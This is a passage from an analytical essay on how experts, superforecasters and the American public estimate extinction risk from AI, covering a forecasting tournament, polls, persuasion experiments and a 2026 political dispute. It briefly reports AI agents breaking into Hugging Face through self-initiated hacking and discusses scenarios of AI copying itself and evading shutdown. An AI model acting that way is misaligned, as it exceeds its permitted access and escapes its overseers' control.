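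Technical expertise is therefore more useful for judging whether the AI risk claim is worth considering than for estimating its probability. If the claim depended on an elementary mistake about how AI works, AI researchers should be the first to notice. Yet half of those who replied in 2024 gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Even if worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply as others, about a quarter of all those invited would give at least that chance. These results make an elementary mistake unlikely, but they are only weak evidence that the true probability is nearer 10% than 1% or 30%, since nobody has shown that AI researchers can tell those probabilities apart.

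## A forecasting tournament that failed to bring the two sides together

Superforecasters have a measured record of good predictions, although mostly over periods of two years or less. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people can predict better, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts argued about the dangers facing humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions.

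### Four months of argument

The 169 participants worked from June to October 2022. Two posts written jointly with FRI give different numbers of superforecasters. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Williams counts 89 superforecasters. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. FRI set 172 questions about subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, some covering the next few years and others looking to 2100.

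Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage they could read another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the process was meant to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

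The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) cannot check forecasts about 2100 in time to pay people for accuracy. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the bonuses it explored instead, for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. Nobody yet knows whether this skill is an early sign of good long-range judgement, but FRI is testing it.

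| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts in the first two rows are the AI experts.

Even the superforecasters, the less worried group, considered AI a serious danger compared with other risks. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that they put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Someone who wants governments to treat AI as a priority alongside nuclear war could cite these forecasts.

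The same commenter reported that experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. For AI, the ratio was nearly eight. The gap over AI is much wider in percentage points but similar as a ratio. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so some of the disagreement was probably about extreme events in general.

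Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that "neither side materially moved the other's views".

The figures may depend on how FRI asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could change a figure like 0.38% a great deal.

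### Eight weeks on one question

The participants may never have had a proper argument. One recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, in which feedback usually took more than a week to arrive. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before.

FRI tested this explanation in a smaller study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results the following March. The study had 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker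 that funds AI safety work and paid for this study, recommended many of them.

FRI paid participants by the hour. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics had a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's views.

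Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
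| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end. Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so the group's median rose while its mean fell.

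The strict definition of a catastrophe did not explain the gap either. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' median forecasts were 32% and 1%.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case much as the other group described it. For example, both gave the difficulty of killing everyone as one of the sceptics' main arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to summarize an argument without fully understanding it. But it would be hard to say that these sceptics disagreed because they had never heard the case for worrying.

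### What would have changed their minds

FRI and the participants also looked for events that could settle some of the disagreement by 2030. They collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.

A good question needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect on people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, she has to lower her estimate to about 15.7%, because the two possibilities must average out at 20%. The value of the question to her is

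*c* · *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) · *D*(*p*₀, *p*), where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is her present estimate, *c* is the chance of the event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are her estimates if the event does or doesn't happen. *D* is zero when an answer leaves her estimate unchanged and grows as her estimate moves. With logarithms to base 10, the value comes to 0.0045, about 2% of what she would learn by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The worried group's best questions scored about the same.

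The table below gives median forecasts for some of the most informative events. Before considering any of these events, the two sides had median forecasts of 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
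| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

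For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if three of the five safety researchers, a group that included Rohin Shah, became much less worried. Giving more weight to your own side can be reasonable rather than blind loyalty, because if someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too.

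Answering the question about AI copying itself would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but it would remove only about 5% of a typical disagreement. Most of that would come from the worried group becoming slightly less worried if testers found nothing by 2030. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely.

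Anyone with a very low estimate has to expect small changes to it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradiction, also see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The small changes the sceptics expected are therefore not evidence that they were stubborn.

Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, which includes hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030, and the median worried participant gave it 30%. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved such hacking, though it is debatable whether stopping those agents counts as disabling the system. Even if it does, the median sceptic had expected such an event to raise their estimate of AI risk only to 0.20%.

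Forecasts of this kind change easily. In one question's scenario, AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median worried participant put the risk of existential catastrophe in that case at 37% after ten minutes of thought, but the median after an hour was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Worried participants also often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some later lowered them because policymakers had taken an interest.

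### Which claim is extraordinary

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves, because many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

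The two sides also broke the problem into steps differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction requires three things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then 0.8%. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 49%. Each step has the same 20% chance of failure, but the second risk is about 60 times the first because a single failure is enough to cause extinction, whereas in the first case people get further chances to prevent it.

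Sceptics and worried participants gave similar odds that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. But the median sceptic didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society would be slow to adopt new systems. These arguments resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology.

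The groups were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less severe than extinction, such as the loss of half the population or a very low quality of life. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of at least one such outcome, and the median worried participant 40%. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, and the sceptics expected most of it later. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' long-term concern, but their 30% includes outcomes less severe than extinction, so it doesn't show that the groups agree about extinction.

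These sceptics had not dismissed the AI risk claim. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

### Why the gap stayed open

People who fear that AI will kill everyone have more reason than others to become experts on the subject. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), and one commenter suggested that the experts who finished may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas.

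This probably raised the experts' estimates somewhat but is unlikely to be the main explanation. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was 3%, below the 5% that the AI Impacts survey of the same year found for extinction or permanent disempowerment, although that survey may also have attracted worried researchers. The follow-up can't settle the matter because FRI chose its participants for their opinions. Even experts who chose to study AI risk because they were already worried about it could still be right.

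Selection also affects superforecasters. Many of the questions that earned them the title were about geopolitics. In one large comparison of forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and usually not much changes in seven months. Forecasters who do well on such questions learn to start from a reference class and adjust cautiously. That habit could mislead them about a technology with few good precedents, but without it they would have to rely on long theoretical arguments, which have often been wrong too.

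Neither side had much financial reason to forecast accurately for 2100. Even a fund that paid the winners that year would not help. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so the most profitable forecast of the risk of extinction would be 0%, whatever the participant believed. Paying people to predict one another's forecasts avoids this problem, but it rewards knowing the common opinion and gives nothing extra to someone who is right when everyone else is wrong.

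Weak incentives may explain why people kept their views, but not why the experts were so much more pessimistic. The follow-up points more towards differences in how people reason, particularly in how far they trust a multi-step argument that nobody has tested. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know where these differences come from, but suggest professional training, personality and social pressure as possible causes.

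### The gold medal and other surprises

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
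| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030.

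Experts had given the gold medal almost four times the probability that superforecasters had, so the result favours the experts' view of AI progress by almost four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to one, but this is valid only if the outcomes were independent, and faster progress in language models probably contributed to all of them. The evidence is therefore stronger than four to one but much weaker than 65 to one. It also concerns only the speed of progress, which is one part of the dispute about danger.

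Experts expected too much change in climate technology, though expecting fast change had helped them in another field. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger.

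Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions work well when most questions are about rare events or slow trends, but they would have missed the jump in AI's abilities if it had not yet appeared in the trend.

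FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, so nobody can use these results to decide whose p(doom) to trust. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

FRI has since set up a panel of experts whom it surveys repeatedly about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster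 in 2047. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), FRI says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

If that is right, AGI should probably arrive earlier than these dates, but an earlier arrival might not make sceptics much more worried. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the worried group's figure. If AI did so by then, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

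## What the public believes, and what changes its mind

Forecasting studies ask people to put a number on the risk, while pollsters usually ask the public something easier, such as whether they are "somewhat concerned". Poll results depend heavily on the answer options. In September and October 2026, three American polls on whether AI might end humanity produced headline figures of 73%, 63% and 33%.

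### How all three figures can be right

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

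In a poll for Politico, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online how large the risk is that AI will destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

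Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That figure leaves out people who see a very small risk, though they also think it could happen. Counting them would raise it to 78%.

ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several possible consequences of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That figure excludes anyone who thought the risk was real but not high.

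| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What people judged | Headline figure | Most worried answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Their concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 38% (very concerned) |
| Politico | 13–15 September | The size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 37% (significant or almost certain) |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | 33% (high) |

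The headline figures are 40 points apart, but those in the last column differ by only five, so most of the gap comes from whether the pollster counted the middle answers. The close match is partly luck, because "very concerned" describes a feeling rather than a danger, as "high risk" does.

Agnes, the bridge designer with a p(doom) of 1%, could tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, Politico that the risk is very small, and ABC that it is not high. She would count as worried in the first poll and unworried in the other two without changing her mind.

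The other questions in a poll may matter too. ABC also asked about the risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73% of respondents called high, and of AI eliminating many jobs, which 65% called high. Respondents could express their unease about AI in those answers and call only the dangers they found most likely "high risk". Quinnipiac's respondents may have used the survival question to express unease of any kind. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 80% were concerned about AI in general, including 38% who were very concerned. It would be surprising if almost everyone who worries about AI worried about human survival in particular.

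Concern about survival also doesn't imply a belief that machines will act against people. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, likewise reports that most people worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, but a larger share worry about people using it to harm others. A person who fears only misuse could honestly give the most worried answer in all three polls.

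Small changes in wording may matter less than the choice of scale. In spring 2023, YouGov reworded a question about AI ending the human race so that it no longer assumed AI could do so, then asked it again. The pollster also dropped earlier questions about pausing AI that might have put people in a negative mood. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 10% saying it was impossible. Because YouGov made these changes together and surveyed a slightly different population, opposite effects could have cancelled out, though that seems unlikely.

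### A year of incidents and a flat line

Reuters and Ipsos found in 2026 that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same as in August 2025. In between, AI agents had broken into real companies, and some of the people building them had publicly warned of extinction.

The figure may have been flat for more than a year. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. TechSpot wrongly described the 61% as "over two-thirds". Government Technology reports that 58% feared AI could "risk the future of humankind" and 20% disagreed. Those numbers probably come from the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, because the accompanying figures, 71% worried about permanent job losses and 67% about uncontrollable consequences, match those in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government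 regulation of AI* (2025). The 58% appears to describe all respondents, while the 62% describes voters, so the difference between them is not evidence of a rise.

A question of this kind is poor at detecting changes in opinion. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI had a 2% chance of endangering humankind could already agree that it might. If the break-in at Hugging Face raised their estimate to 20%, they would give the same answer again. The total rises only when people switch from disagreeing to agreeing, and a majority already agreed.

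Opposite shifts in different groups could also cancel out in the overall figures. In May 2023, 70% of Trump's voters saw a threat, compared with 61% of Americans overall. In October 2026, 24% of Republicans told ABC that the risk of extinction was high, compared with 40% of Democrats. The two questions differ, but the change in wording alone would not obviously explain why Republicans went from being more worried to less worried than others.

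Measures of how strongly people feel about AI did rise. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. YouGov headlined its survey of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Other measures barely changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 18% a positive one, the same as in the spring. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The poll's margin of error was three points, so that rise could be chance.

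Most likely, many people who were already uneasy became more so, while few unconcerned people became worried. People may also have seen the incidents as examples of hacking, the AI danger they already found most believable.

Building a trend from polls by different companies can easily mislead. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans" in the summer of 2025. Quinnipiac's figure a year later was 73%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the polls offered different answers. Verasight offered three degrees of concern (extremely, very and somewhat) but only "not at all" for the unconcerned, so a mild sceptic had to choose between that and "somewhat", which 28% chose. Quinnipiac also offered "not so concerned", which 14% chose. Verasight's question was also about domination, which is not the same as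 extinction.

American figures are a poor guide to opinion in other countries. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, summarized by the Social Science Research Council, people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous. Across all the countries, almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous, and many were both. The survey was about products and services that use AI, so it doesn't show whether people in more nervous countries also take extinction more seriously.

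### Agreeing with a statement and caring about it

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI as important.

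If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so but don't rank AI among their top two issues, about 2% think extinction likely and do rank AI that highly. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73 ranked AI in their top two, or between 5% and 6%. Rounding could account for the whole difference. Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were therefore hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

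Some respondents may not care, and some probably had no settled opinion until they were asked for one in Jain's poll. Others may have had reasons to rank AI low. The statement gave no timeframe, and a voter who expects extinction in 300 years can sensibly put rent first. Some may think no candidate would do anything about the risk, and some, like Agnes, may not know what would help. The poll also ended on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and the public quarrel of September, so voters may rank AI higher now.

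Support for policy is much broader than one would expect from the 6%, but respondents give up nothing by expressing it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view and eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Few people would be likely to tell a pollster that they wanted it out of human control.

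How many Americans want to stop AI depends on the alternatives:

- Politico contrasted pausing AI development with continuing it, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue.
- Quinnipiac offered four options. Stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated attracted 30%, and 47% preferred slowing down.
- CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

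So some of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have preferred a slowdown. Competition with China also makes public opinion harder to interpret. The Reuters/Ipsos respondents chose safe and responsible development over staying ahead of the world by 73% to 23%. Yet most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. If "most" means more than half, over a fifth of Americans must hold both views, and no question in either poll made them say which they would give up.

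People's behaviour is a stricter test of their concern, and so far it shows little alarm. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of those who used AI every day said they were worried about it. Their worry may still be sincere, because one person giving up chatbots would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The strongest opposition to AI is to data centres. ABC found that 66% opposed building new ones in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. People who oppose a data centre because of its effect on water or electricity prices are objecting to present harms, whatever they think about extinction.

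### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often argue that discussing extinction risk from AI does damage, because attention is limited and the discussion draws concern away from biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. Ng made a version of this argument in 2015 when he complained about policymakers chasing a "phantom". A listener who accepts it has a reason to dismiss warnings of AI risk without asking whether they are true.

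Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in 2025 with three preregistered online experiments involving 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits. Then they measured how concerned participants were about both catastrophic and immediate dangers.

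The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

The experiments found no distraction, and unlike small experiments, they were probably large enough to detect any effect big enough to worry about, at least in the minutes after people read the headlines. If two groups have about 1,000 people each, the difference between their averages is accurate to within about 0.09 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individuals differ), with 95% confidence.

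A few headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, though. Most participants had probably seen warnings of AI catastrophe long before the study. If those warnings had already distracted them, they had done so equally in every group, so comparing the groups could not reveal it. The test also took place in one sitting, so it doesn't show whether the extra concern about catastrophe lasted until the next day.

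Measuring distraction through concern is also difficult because people can be very concerned about any number of things at once but can have only two top issues. In Jain's poll, voters' beliefs about extinction and their political priorities were almost unrelated, so a study could find concern unchanged and still miss a change in priorities. A better study would randomly show some participants a warning, then have all of them divide a fixed budget between preventing fraud, retraining workers and preventing a catastrophe.

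The critics' strongest worry may be about how legislators and charities use their time and money, rather than what the public believes. A parliamentary committee that spends months on extinction has less time for hiring software, and a charity that funds work on extinction has less money for other problems. Survey experiments can't measure this. Researchers would have to count hearings, laws and grants, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings, which is difficult.

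Polls show that present harms have not faded from view. ABC's survey followed a month in which warnings of extinction dominated the news, yet more Americans saw a high risk of hacking, job losses, dependence on AI for decisions (62%) and greater inequality (54%) than of extinction. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. That pattern fits a general unease about AI better than the idea that worry about one risk reduces worry about others, although job losses might have ranked even higher in a month with fewer warnings of extinction.

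### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard about an hour of argument, rather than the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi gave people. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes presenting the case of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

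*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event whose attendees answered the same anonymous questions beforehand and afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

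The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
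| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers raised their estimates the most. This makes sense if the talk told them things the others already knew. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. The decline among experts should carry no weight, since it is based on two people.

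Kestin and Soares report that the data from the least familiar group are 512 times as likely under their best-fitting hypothesis as under the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down. This figure comes from only nine people who moved, all of them up. The best-fitting hypothesis is therefore that everyone who moves goes up, which gives this result a probability of one. If people were equally likely to move either way, the probability would be 1 in 2<sup>9</sup>, or 1 in 512. Choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data also overstates the support for it. The result is still good evidence that the newcomers who moved did not move at random, but not that the argument moved them.

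That would require a control group, and there was none. People who have just heard a speaker say that everyone will die know what answer would please him, and anonymity removes only part of the pressure to give it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this. They could have partly addressed the problem by randomly choosing half the audience to answer the second survey before the talk, although this would not show how much of any difference in answers came from wanting to agree with the speaker. They also asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when people who had just learned a great deal might well decide that they had known little.

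Some of the people who were least impressed may have dropped out. Of the 129 who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete a second that could be matched to it. If none of those 40 raised their estimates, the share of participants who did would fall from 33% to 22%.

The audience was also very unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. People who dismiss the subject at first hearing don't give up an evening for a talk with this title, so the study doesn't show whether an hour with Soares would win them over or confirm their suspicions.

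Confidence also rose, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among newcomers, by 0.80. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It might equally be a sign of overconfidence, since someone who hears one hour of argument, most of it from an advocate, can form an opinion without learning the best objections to it. The speaker also co-wrote the study, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it.

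Unlike the Harvard newcomers, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study barely changed their minds, but they had already argued their case in the tournament. Perhaps arguments change minds mainly when people first hear them, and after that people know which replies they find convincing. This explanation would also fit Field's small experiment on AI researchers, which found no clear change.

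### Who gives the warning

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi varied the message. Testing whether the messenger matters requires giving different people the same words under different names, as Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss did at Yale in an experiment published in 1951. Students read articles on subjects such as whether atomic-powered submarines could be built soon. Some students saw Robert Oppenheimer named as the source of the submarine article, and others saw the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately afterwards, the trusted sources had changed more opinions than the distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claim better than its source.

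If the same thing happens with AI, someone who rejects a warning today because it came from the head of an AI company may partly accept it next month. A trusted messenger's advantage would also fade. This is only an extrapolation from students reading about submarines, and people now hear about AI's critics and promoters so often that they may not forget the source.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. But TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that in the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought these executives sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. At least some people must therefore distrust the executives in general and still think they mean what they say about extinction. That can be reasonable, just as someone who distrusts tobacco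 executives might believe one who admits that smoking kills.

Politicians may be more influential messengers than scientists or executives, because people who can't check a claim often follow their party. The reversal between Republicans and Democrats since 2023 would fit this, particularly now that Trump has called the warnings a hoax. But Democrats could also have turned against AI because they associate the companies with his administration. In late 2024, the Rutgers survey still found them more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest (56% against 45%). A CBS poll taken during September's arguments found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people of both parties the same warning, with a randomly chosen Republican or Democratic politician endorsing or dismissing it.

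## Hoax or sales pitch: the dispute of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Two days later, President Trump called the danger a hoax in a series of posts.

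People soon merged the two researchers' claims. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) described a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030.

Coxon repeated an existing warning and offered no new argument for it. But he was an insider who had probably given up millions of dollars in shares to say it, and many people took that as a sign that he meant it. Politicians noticed too. When Nate Soares, whose talk at Harvard had made some of his audience more worried, went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, about six came by with questions.

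### "We've all seen this movie before"

Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax "no different from" the Russia investigation and his impeachments, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. He also compared it with climate change and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump's adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

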